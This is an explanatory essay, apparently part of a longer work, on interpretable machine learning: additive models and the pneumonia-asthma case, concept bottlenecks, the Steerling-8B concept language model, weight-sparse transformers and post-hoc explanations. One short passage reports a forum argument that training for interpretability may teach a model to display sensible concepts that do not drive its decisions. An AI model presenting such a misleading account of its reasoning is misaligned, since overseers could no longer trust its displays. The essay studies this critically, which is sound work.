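All the curves start out flat. The algorithm takes one feature, such as income, and fits a tree that splits the borrowers into two groups, for example at an income of 28,000. It calculates a correction for each group, multiplies it by the learning rate (0.015 by default for classification), and adds the result to the income curve. It then fits a tree for the next feature to the remaining errors, and after the last feature it returns to the first. It can repeat this cycle thousands of times, and stops when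 the error on records it has set aside no longer improves.

This can produce far more trees than an ordinary boosted model, but each tree uses only one feature, so the trees that use income add up to a single income curve. A typical boosted tree with six levels splits on several features, so a collection of such trees cannot be separated into one curve per feature.

The small steps matter when features are correlated. If the algorithm made the full correction each time, whichever of income and savings came first would get most of the credit for what they both predict. With small steps in rotation, the order hardly matters. However, InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* notes that the software stopped using pure rotation by default in February 2024. It now takes most of its steps on whichever feature helps most, which can improve accuracy but also change the graphs. An administrator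 who compares this year's curves with those from 2023 should check whether the software changed before looking for a change in the borrowers.

The algorithm repeats this process on 14 random samples of the records, each leaving out 15%, and averages the resulting curves. Where the 14 curves disagree, the graph shows wide error bars. In a standard dataset on American incomes, the bars for age widen after 70 because the data include few people that old, so the curve is less reliable there.

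Finally, the algorithm freezes the single-feature curves and looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. Forty-six features make 1,035 pairs, so fitting them all would be slow. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method called FAST, which quickly ranks the pairs by how well they match those errors. The analyst decides how many to keep, and the algorithm fits them with the same small steps. It uses at most 64 bins per feature for pairs, because 1,024 bins per feature would make a table of about a million cells.

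Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced the trees with a separate neural network for each feature. Each network takes in one number and returns one number, so a graph can show everything it does, even though nobody can read its weights. The researchers found these models about as accurate as tree-based additive models. The networks are easier than trees to combine with other neural components, and one model can predict several outcomes at once. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, explain that Agarwal and colleagues also designed a unit that helps the networks learn jagged curves, because real data often contain sudden jumps.

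### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.) The team still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

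*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Another program in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably also noticed breathing problems sooner and sought help earlier. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent home the patients who most needed intensive care.

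Measuring accuracy on test data couldn't reveal this problem, because the asthma patients in that data had received the same intensive care. A model that predicted a low risk for them was therefore more accurate.

The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. They rejected neural networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against dying of pneumonia. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could change the asthma weight from negative to positive or zero.

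Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had a graph for each of the 46 features and 10 more for pairs of features, and it was at least as accurate as the other methods they tried. The asthma graph had two values, no and yes, and the risk was lower for yes. They describe repairing the graph either by setting it all to zero or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because the software shifts every graph to average zero over the training patients, removing one doesn't change the average prediction.

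They also found problems that the 1990s team had missed. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Apparently, whoever recorded the data entered 0 for every normal heart rate, and 91% of patients had a 0. If a hospital had started to enter real heart rates such as 80, the model would have been using a part of the curve with no data behind it.

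The case is strong evidence that a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous if its predictions change patients' treatment. It's weaker evidence for additive models in particular, because a rule learner found the asthma problem first and Caruana and colleagues already knew to look for it. The chest-pain and lung-disease graphs are better evidence, since the earlier team hadn't spotted either pattern, but the explanation for the patterns is still a guess. The researchers only inferred from the simpler models that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, and no hospital used the networks, so nobody knows how much harm they would have done. Someone with only a network could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" for a few patients and seen whether the predicted risk fell. But they would have had to think of asthma first, whereas the graphs show every feature whether or not anyone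 suspects a problem with it.

The researchers asked the doctors about the asthma rule only because its direction surprised them. If intensive care had cancelled out only half of the extra risk from asthma, the rule learner or the graph would have shown asthma raising the risk a little. That would have looked sensible, and the researchers might never have asked.

The repair isn't straightforward either. If nearly all asthma patients received intensive care, the data can't show how high to redraw the asthma graph, and setting it to zero treats asthma as harmless. Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column doesn't solve the problem, and correlated features may then carry part of the same pattern. He also points out that an insurer estimating how many patients will die under current care should leave the graph as it is. Whether a pattern is an error therefore depends on how people will use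 the predictions, which the graph can't show.

### Constraints an expert can set in advance

Experts often know something about a curve's shape before they see any data. A lender would expect risk never to fall as missed payments increase, but a freely fitted curve may dip at four missed payments just because few borrowers had exactly four. A *monotone* constraint keeps the curve from changing direction.

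An analyst can force a curve to be monotone during training, but InterpretML's documentation recommends against it because the algorithm may compensate by bending the curve of a correlated feature, which hides the violation there. It suggests training without the constraint and then replacing the curve with the closest monotone one. For example, suppose the income curve should never rise as income increases, but its values across four equally common income bands are 0.2, −0.1, 0.0 and −0.4. The adjustment replaces the two middle values with their average, −0.05.

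This adjustment doesn't change the pair terms. In the loan example, a raise to 60,000 lowered the income term by 0.2 and increased the pair term by 0.1. If the pair term had increased by 0.3 instead, earning more would have raised the applicant's risk, even though the income curve only falls. InterpretML therefore advises leaving out every pair that contains a feature whose overall effect must be monotone.

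Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, set out a longer list of criteria for regulated lending. Both worked on model risk at the American bank Wells Fargo. Supervisors expected banks to evaluate whether a model was conceptually sound, which includes checking that its effects agree with business knowledge, for instance that a worse credit score means a higher risk of default. The main criteria are:

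- additivity: the features' effects add up separately
- sparsity: the model has few features and terms
- linearity: the effects are straight lines
- smoothness: the curves have no sudden jumps
- monotonicity: the curves go only up or only down where experts expect it
- visualizability: a person can see each effect on a graph

They also prefer models that don't merge many features into artificial ones or divide borrowers into many segments with different formulas. A model gets four stars on a criterion if it always meets it, three if an analyst can easily make it do so, two if it can meet it only roughly, and one if it can't meet it. They give additive models 3.5 stars overall, both for explaining single predictions and for understanding the model as a whole. Decision trees get 4 for single predictions but only 2.5 for the whole model, because following one path is much easier than taking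 in all of them. The ratings are the judgement of two experienced people, and it would be useful to know whether loan officers and examiners agree.

The criteria can also conflict with the data. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues think changes in activity and insurance after retirement might explain the jump. A smoothness constraint would have flattened it whether or not it was real.

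Other constraints control how the pairs relate to the single curves. GAMI-Net, a neural additive model that Zhang helped develop, includes a pair of features only if at least one of them already has its own curve. It also discourages pair terms from repeating what the single curves show. Without such a constraint, you could subtract 0.2 from the income curve at 60,000 and add 0.2 to the pair term at that income, which would change both graphs without changing any prediction.

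An analyst can also steer training towards fairness. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, tuned an EBM that predicts who earns more than $50,000, with a penalty for making that prediction at different rates for men and women. The average size of the contribution from sex fell from 0.44 to 0.14, with almost no loss of accuracy. The predictions may still depend on sex nearly as much as before, since the data also include a column with the values "husband" and "wife".

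### Choosing pairs, and having too many

How much pairs improve a model depends on the data. Koike used 13 features to predict hourly bicycle rentals. An EBM with only single-feature curves had a typical error of about 100 rentals. Adding 65 pairs, at a setting of five per feature, cut this to 49. The time of day probably matters differently on working days and weekends, which single curves can't capture. On a diabetes dataset with 21 features, the same setting allows 105 pairs, but adding pairs increased the AUC only from 0.829 to 0.831. An analyst should therefore train the model with and without pairs before asking anyone to read the extra graphs.

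If readers can manage only a few pairs, the choice of pairs matters. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) choose them using a *tabular foundation model*, a large neural network pretrained on many tables that predicts on a new table without being retrained. Their method, TabDistill, gives the dataset to one such model, TabPFN. For each record, TabDistill hides different combinations of features and measures how the prediction changes, to find which features matter together. The combinations it finds most often become terms in an EBM.

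Tests on 79 datasets compared nine methods for choosing one to eight combinations of features. TabDistill's average rank was 3.5 for predicting quantities and 3.1 for predicting categories, against 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST (lower is better). Ranks don't measure the size of the improvements, and the choice of method mattered less as the number of combinations grew. All the datasets had fewer than ten features, and so at most 36 pairs. A bank's model with 100 features would have 4,950 pairs to choose from, and these results don't show how well TabDistill would work there. TabDistill can also select combinations of three features, which don't fit on a single heat map.

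A reader can still follow every prediction the finished EBM makes, because TabPFN, which is a black box, takes no part in them. However, the reader can't tell exactly why TabDistill picked one pair over another.

Adding pairs can make a model unreadable well before it stops improving accuracy. InterpretML now includes three pairs per feature by default for classification, so a model with 20 features has 20 curves and 60 heat maps. Each feature appears in six pairs on average, so someone who wants to know how income affects the prediction typically has to combine seven graphs instead of reading one. According to InterpretML, 25 to 50 pairs per feature often give the best accuracy for predicting quantities, but this is usually too many to interpret.

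A model can also have too many features to review, even before anyone adds pairs. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 features and 4,456 graphs in total. At a minute per graph, reading it would take 74 hours. They instead looked at the six largest contributions for each of three patients. That could be enough for an operator, since the researchers estimate that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. An administrator looking for another problem like the asthma one would have to check every graph, because it could be in any of them. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) develops one remedy, in which the model selects a smaller set of features and pairs during training.

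Even a single pair of factors can be too complicated to check. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that an EBM with automatically chosen pairs is transparent, but that experts can't necessarily justify what it has learned. Koike thinks many heat maps are too irregular to compare with what people know about the subject, and restricts each one to a single hill or valley. In the *Titanic* model, one hill raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, which a reader can check against history. On the bicycle data, a model with 15 of these simple graphs had a typical error of 66 rentals, much better than the model with 13 single curves but clearly worse than the EBM with its 65 extra heat maps.

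## The case for building readable parts into neural networks and language models

An additive model needs columns that mean something, such as income or age, and photographs and text have none. A computer receives a photograph as millions of pixel brightness values, and a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how risk changes with the brightness of one pixel. In a letter, the word "default" can count for or against the writer, depending on the words around it. Neural networks can handle such data because they build their own features over many layers of calculation, but people usually can't tell what those features stand for.

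Some researchers therefore keep the neural network but train it differently. They force its calculation through parts that a person can name, or leave it so few connections that a person can trace them. They think this is better than explaining the network afterwards, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions and does not encourage a structure that a later explanation could recover.

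### What counts as built in

A developer can attach a readable display to any network, so it is useful to have a test that distinguishes built-in parts from labels added later. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose that a readable part counts as built in only if it lies on the path of calculation, so that changing it directly changes the output.

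One test of a readable part is whether changing it changes the model's output. The points for a late bill in a loan scoring table pass this test, because changing them changes the total. Now suppose a small second network reads a language model's internal numbers and outputs the description "this letter is about debt". The description may well be right, but it fails the test, because changing "debt" to "gardening" doesn't change the language model's answer.

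The test leaves a lot open, since changing almost any number inside a black box also changes its output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set out stricter conditions:

- the readable part helps to produce the output
- its stated contribution correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes it
- the change is of a kind that the network met in training
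- the part's name accurately describes what it represents
- the readable parts together account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developers report the rest

A good design can guarantee by arithmetic that the readable parts' contributions are correct, but the finished model still has to be tested to find out whether those parts are named correctly and how much of the prediction comes from them.

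### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of named concepts through which a network's prediction has to pass. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. One part of the network turns the input x into concept values c, and another turns those values into the label y:

x → c → y

For every training example, the developers need both the correct label and the correct concept values. Training then minimises two losses together:

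total loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The prediction loss is large when the final label is wrong, and the concept loss is large when the concept values differ from those in the training data. λ sets the weight of the concept loss.

Take a made-up network that recognises goldfinches from two concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1. Its last step is a simple sum:

score = 3 × yellow breast + 2 × black wings − 3

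In one photograph the wings are in shade, so the network gives "yellow breast" 0.9 and "black wings" only 0.2. The score is 0.1, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 52%. A birdwatcher can see that the wings are black and changes the 0.2 to 1. The score rises to 1.7 and the probability to 85%, without any retraining. Changing a SHAP value wouldn't change the prediction, because the model doesn't use SHAP values to make it.

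Such a network can't use information that its concepts leave out. If two species differ only in their beaks, and beak shape isn't one of the concepts, the network can't tell them apart. Labelling the concepts also takes a lot of work. Gao and colleagues describe several ways to recover the accuracy lost to missing information. Some designs represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, which leaves room for shades of meaning. Others add a side channel that carries unlabelled information around the concepts.

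Gao and colleagues still count designs with a side channel as built in, though they say the explanations from these designs match the computation less closely. In the goldfinch example, if the side channel also carries information about the wings, the birdwatcher's correction changes only part of what the network uses. One language model, CB-LLM, counters this by training the side channel to contain as little information as possible about the named concepts. The concept values themselves can also carry hidden extra information, a problem known as concept leakage.

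*Prototype networks*, from about the same period, use stored examples instead of named concepts. The network compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and chooses a label from the similarities. It might identify a sparrow because the head closely resembles the head in a stored sparrow photograph. Rudin helped develop a well-known version for images. The comparison is part of the calculation, but it uses the network's internal numbers, so a person may think the network matched the colour when it matched the texture. Madsen and colleagues mention a 2026 successor, PRISM, which forms each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples.

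### Steerling-8B and its library of concepts

Most of these networks were small and had few concepts. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the AI company Guide Labs announced a much larger one, a language model with about 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues made one. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each about a paragraph long. The language model Mistral Small tagged each chunk with 10 to 15 words or phrases, which produced about 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, so "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. The team discarded about 17,000 groups whose tags didn't belong together, and Mistral Small wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group.

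After the team merged near-duplicates and added a few separate lists, they had 33,732 labels. About 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and 8 concern how an AI system should behave. Nearly all the rest are topics, and 38% of all the labels fall under science.

A smaller model then learned to assign the labels and applied them to the 11 billion chunks of text that Steerling would train on. The labels are fairly loose. Mistral Small rated a sample of them from 1 to 5 for how clearly the concept was present in the chunk, and the average was 2.94, where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present.

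Mistral Small could have given convincing names to groups of words that nobody would recognise as a concept, so Madsen and colleagues also ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that appear unusually often in chunks with that label. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from.

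| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the names fit the words, at least for the sampled concepts, but it doesn't show that Steerling uses each concept in the sense of its name. To check that, the team looked at which words each concept makes most likely in the finished model, and had Mistral Small rate how well those words matched the concept's name. The average rating was about 3.8 out of 5, between a partial and a good match, but Mistral Small was rating names it had written itself.

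### How the concept module works

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, Steerling's 32 layers produce a *hidden state*, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the token there and its context. In an ordinary model, an output layer uses this list to score every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely. Most language models write one token after another, but Steerling is a diffusion model that fills in blanks, in blocks of 64 tokens.

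Steerling's concept module sits between the 32 layers and the output layer. It splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each named concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers. The module estimates how strongly each concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies the concept's list by that value, and adds up the results. It does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model formed during training. The residual is what the concepts don't account for. For each token, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones.

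The output layer only multiplies and adds, so every score also splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. Suppose a token scores 3.4.

| Part | Contribution | After removing the named concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2.1 | 0 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | **3.4** | **1.3** |

The odds between two tokens are e to the power of the difference between their scores. If a second token scores 3.0 and removing the named concepts doesn't affect it, the odds of the first token against the second start at e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1. The removal lowers them to e^−1.7, or about 1 to 5.5, which is about an eightfold fall (a factor of e^2.1). Real concepts affect many tokens, so removing one means recalculating all the scores.

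In training, the usual language loss rewards good text, and a concept loss rewards agreement with the labels. Because a label covers a whole chunk and doesn't mark the exact token, the concept loss uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the module gives a concept values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, the combined value is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. Two more losses train the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss and to overlap with them as little as possible.

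### How much bypasses the named concepts

The residual makes this a much looser bottleneck than the one in the goldfinch example. It equals the hidden state minus all the concepts, so the three parts always add up to the hidden state that entered the module. In normal use, an engineer could delete the whole module and Steerling would write the same text. The module still passes Gao and colleagues' test, because editing a concept while leaving the residual alone does change the scores. Training makes the network rely on its concepts, which the arithmetic alone wouldn't do, by randomly deleting part of the residual so that the network can't depend on it.

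*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter version of the module with no residual, so the output layer received only the concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two versions in a smaller model. On a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, where guessing scores 25%, the model scored about 36% with the residual and 31% without it, so they kept the residual.

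Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several tests. The two results are compatible, because the finished model had the residual during training. The small effect suggests that the finished model relies mostly on its concepts, but not that it could have learned as much without a residual.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions in Steerling's base model, and 89.3% after they trained it to follow instructions. The residual accounts for the other 11 or 12%. The concept figures include unnamed concepts, whose share could be large. In the worked example, all the concepts together account for 85% of the score, but the named ones account for only 62%. The share of Steerling's predictions that bypasses named concepts is therefore the residual's 11 or 12% plus the unnamed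 concepts' share.

People can name some of the unnamed concepts afterwards. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs looked at which words each unnamed concept makes most likely, and found concepts for British spellings, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On a measure of coherence, the unnamed concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and the named ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A name added at this stage is a post-hoc explanation of a built-in part, so it needs checking like any other post-hoc explanation.

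*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that training a model to look interpretable may teach it to display sensible concepts that have no effect on its decisions. This can't be entirely true of the output layer, where the displayed contributions are part of the score. The worry is more serious for the 32 preceding layers, which may already have determined the answer before the module represents it as concepts.

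### Tracing an output back

Steerling offers three ways to examine a passage it has written. The most direct is to add up each concept's contributions over the passage and rank the concepts. This is exact because it only repeats the calculation that produced the scores.

The software measures how much each word in the prompt mattered by moving it step by step from a blank to its actual value and adding up the effect on the score. Steerling was trained to fill in blanks, so they are normal inputs for it, unlike SHAP's substitute values. Ordinary language models have no equivalent of these blanks. The method shows only how much a word mattered, not how the layers processed it.

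The last tool searches the 11 billion training chunks for those most similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues say in the later paper that it measures similarity and doesn't estimate what the model would have written without those chunks, although Guide Labs' announcement presents it as finding the training data that "drove the output". The stored index comes from a different model, so another small network first translates Steerling's internal numbers into that model's format. The search can help somebody find a likely source for a statement, but it can't prove that the model learned the statement there.

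### Steering

Because each concept has its own list of numbers, an operator can try to steer the model by adding that list to the hidden state or subtracting it. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) suggests using this method to repair harmful behaviour. If a prompt leads the model to write instructions for making explosives, an auditor looks up the concepts behind the output and suppresses them. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes another method, which sets a concept's contribution to zero inside the module.

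Suppressing a concept by subtracting it can also raise the probability of words that the concept had made less likely. This happened with "problem" and "breakpoints" when Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept about academic publishing. They now subtract a concept's effect only from the words it makes more likely.

Adding a concept by steering worked less well than the design suggests. For 72 random concepts, the team compared steering with just putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. An AI judge gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality.

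| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, before extra training | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text, and about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered. The model had not been trained with such interventions, so the team added some training with them, which improved the scores for both concept expression and text quality. Quality still stayed well below that of prompting, so prompting remains the better choice for an operator who wants text on a certain topic. Steering is more useful where a prompt won't work, for example when an administrator wants to suppress a topic whatever users ask.

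Correcting mistakes is harder still. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling alongside an ordinary language model and replaced Steerling's concept values with chosen ones, much as the birdwatcher did. It concludes that methods of this kind can't correct language models' errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. The paper describes Steerling's concepts as medical, but only about 8% fall under medicine, so the library may have lacked some of the concepts needed for the corrections.

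### What the module costs in accuracy

Opponents of this approach expect a readable model to fall further behind as models grow. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training models with and without the concept module, at sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion trained parameters. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary models that generate one token at a time.

The penalty for including the module showed no sign of growing with scale. In the diffusion models, doubling the compute reduced the loss by about 3.6% without the module and 4.9% with it. The smallest models started at a disadvantage because they had to include the full concept library, which made up 89% of their trained parameters. That disadvantage shrank as the models grew, so the faster improvement doesn't mean that the module helps. In Steerling, the module accounts for about 4% of the trained parameters.

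The evidence is weaker at full size, because Steerling used about 250 times as much computing as the largest models in these comparisons. The team used the smaller models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

The smaller models also became easier to interpret as they grew, by all four of the team's measures. For example, their concepts matched the labels better and accounted for more of the prediction. Further training doesn't always preserve such gains. When the team trained Steerling to follow instructions, the measured overlap between its named and unnamed concepts worsened, rising from 1.5 to 2.9. This matters to users because the instruction-following version powers Clarity, the platform that Plant and Guo (2026) presented in June in *Introducing Clarity*.

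Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling with open models of similar size whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The scores are averages over seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-following ones.

| Model | Base | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** | **33.6** |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
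| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 11% below the average of the other six, close to the 10% that Madsen and colleagues report. The instruction-following version scores about 26% below the average of the five models it is compared with, a much larger gap that their 10% figure does not include.

The paired experiments suggest that the module reduces performance only slightly. They isolate its effect much better than the two gaps do, because other differences between the models also affected those gaps. The other models had more computing power, and Steerling's training text contained little mathematics or code. A badly chosen training schedule also lowered Steerling's score on a broad knowledge test by about a quarter from its peak, which the team had to repair with extra training.

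### Weight-sparse transformers

Steerling's designers leave the layers below the module unchanged. OpenAI researchers tried to make the layers themselves readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, normally connects almost everything to everything else. The researchers forced most of its *weights*, the strengths of these connections, to be exactly zero, so each internal unit has only a few connections to follow.

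The researchers looked for *circuits*, the smallest parts of the network that can do a given task alone. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow each step in the circuit for this task: one unit detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that type from the opening mark to the end of the text.

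On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predict text about equally well. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed. This is stronger evidence that the model relied on the circuit than a convincing diagram would be.

A weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of the same ability. The researchers also struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while Steerling has billions. They tested only simple tasks that they had picked in advance, and an administrator who understands a circuit for closing quotation marks still doesn't know what else the network might do.

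The same weight can also belong to several circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, therefore studied single weights instead of whole tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have a meaning that people can describe, far more than in dense models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, since they do nothing. That's fair, but it means the share of all weights with an explanation can be high even when many of the non-zero weights have none. The models were again small. Pythia-70m, the dense model used for comparison, has about 70 million weights.

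The OpenAI team has also begun to link sparse models to existing dense ones. They train a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' internal numbers so that layers from one can replace layers of the other. This could let people study a capable model through a readable copy. But the dense model would not use the copy to compute its own outputs, so people would have to check how faithful the copy is, as with any post-hoc explanation.

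### The layers that stay unread

Only the last step of Steerling is inherently interpretable. Madsen and colleagues make a similar point and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

Suppose a bank used Steerling to draft decisions on loan applications, and the screen showed that a concept named "credit risk" had made the word "refuse" more likely. The loan officer could have guessed that the model connected the letter with credit risk, and she still wouldn't know whether it had misread a date or ignored a guarantor. Ismail and colleagues can trace a concept back to the words in the prompt that activated it, so she might find that the sentence about a late bill mattered most. But she couldn't see how the 32 layers got from that sentence to "credit risk", whereas with the loan table she could check the whole sum.

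A library of topics is also poorly suited to telling an applicant why a bank refused them, because a topic such as "mortgage lending" describes only what a text is about. Concepts such as "the applicant has missed a payment" would be more useful, and a bank could in principle define and label its own. But Steerling's designers fixed their library before training, so adding concepts would require further training.

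There is also a lot to read, since a letter of 270 tokens, with up to 160 concepts per token, has up to 43,200 contributions. Steerling's software adds up the contributions for each passage and shows the largest. As with Caruana and colleagues' 4,456 graphs, such a list suits an operator better than an administrator. An administrator may miss a small contribution that recurs in thousands of letters unless the software also adds up contributions across cases.

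Steerling is also far behind the strongest current models. Its base version solved 44% of a set of school-level math word problems and 8.5% of a set of short programming exercises, while the best models now solve nearly all of both. The models in the comparison table date from 2023 to early 2025. Developers of leading models also train them much further after the instruction-following stage, often by rewarding successful results. Madsen and colleagues leave this kind of training to future work, and nobody yet knows whether the concepts would keep their meanings through it. They estimate that in a model the size of the leading ones, the concept module would make up less than 1% of the trained numbers. Including it would therefore take little extra computation, but the unread layers beneath it would be much larger than Steerling's.

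## The case for explaining or testing complex models instead

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) that developers should usually pick the model that performs best and explain it afterwards. They prefer a readable model when it is as accurate as a black box, and they accept that the law or ethics may sometimes require exact explanations, which rules out black boxes. But they are less optimistic than Rudin about how often readable models are accurate enough. Other critics of Rudin's position care less about explanations of any kind and would judge a model by how well it works in tests.

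### Keeping the accurate model

Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, 600 of whom have cancer. A black box that detects 90% of the cancers misses 60 people. A readable model that detects 85%, with the same number of false alarms, misses 90. Choosing the readable model leaves 30 more people undiagnosed, and a doctor's ability to follow its calculation doesn't help them. But the black box's extra accuracy helps only if doctors act on it, and a doctor who can't see why the model's result differs from her own judgment may overrule it when it is right.

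Ribeiro and colleagues think interpretable models of text, sound and images inevitably lose accuracy. A short list of rules can't cover the vocabulary of English, let alone the way "not" changes the meaning of the next word. They still seem largely right about language, since Steerling has 32 uninterpreted layers.

They also argue that people often need the reason for one result, which can be much simpler than the whole model. They used LIME to explain why a logistic regression on single words and a neural network both rated the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. LIME showed each explanation as a bar chart of word weights, so a reader could compare them without knowing how either model worked. For the network, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". Only the combination of the two words had made the sentence positive, so a reader who took the chart literally would wrongly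 conclude that "bad" alone makes the network's rating more positive.

Using one explanation method for every model has practical advantages too. If a bank replaces its boosted trees with a neural network, its loan officers can keep using the same screen, whereas if it switches from a rule list to an additive model, it has to teach them to read graphs. The bank can also give different readers explanations of different lengths without changing the model. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

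Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations only approximate the model, but argues that they are still useful. Medical experts often can't describe how they actually reached a judgement, yet hospitals still rely on their explanations. Scientists also learn from idealised models they know to be false. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when they saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the black-box model. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how changing a model's inputs would change its output.

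The comparison with human experts has a weakness, which Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A stated reason can justify a decision without being the real reason for it. Suppose a manager turns down a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own position. Lack of money is a good reason to say no, but finding the money won't change his mind. Likewise, if an explanation wrongly names income as the reason a loan was refused, the applicant could spend a year raising her income without changing the decision.

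### Rebuilding a black box from its explanations

If an explanation really describes how a model uses its features, you should be able to predict the model's output from it. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a test. For SHAP, it works as follows:

1. Train a black box and calculate SHAP values for records in the training data.
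2. For each feature, sort those records into 20 groups by the feature's value, and average the SHAP values in each group. This gives a curve similar to an EBM's.
3. To predict a new case, read one number off each curve and add the numbers to a constant.

Only the constant in the last step is fitted to the data, so a good score has to come from the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer did the same with LIME and with two methods that produce curves directly. Partial dependence plots show the model's average prediction if everybody had the same value for one feature. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in the prediction over many small steps in a feature.

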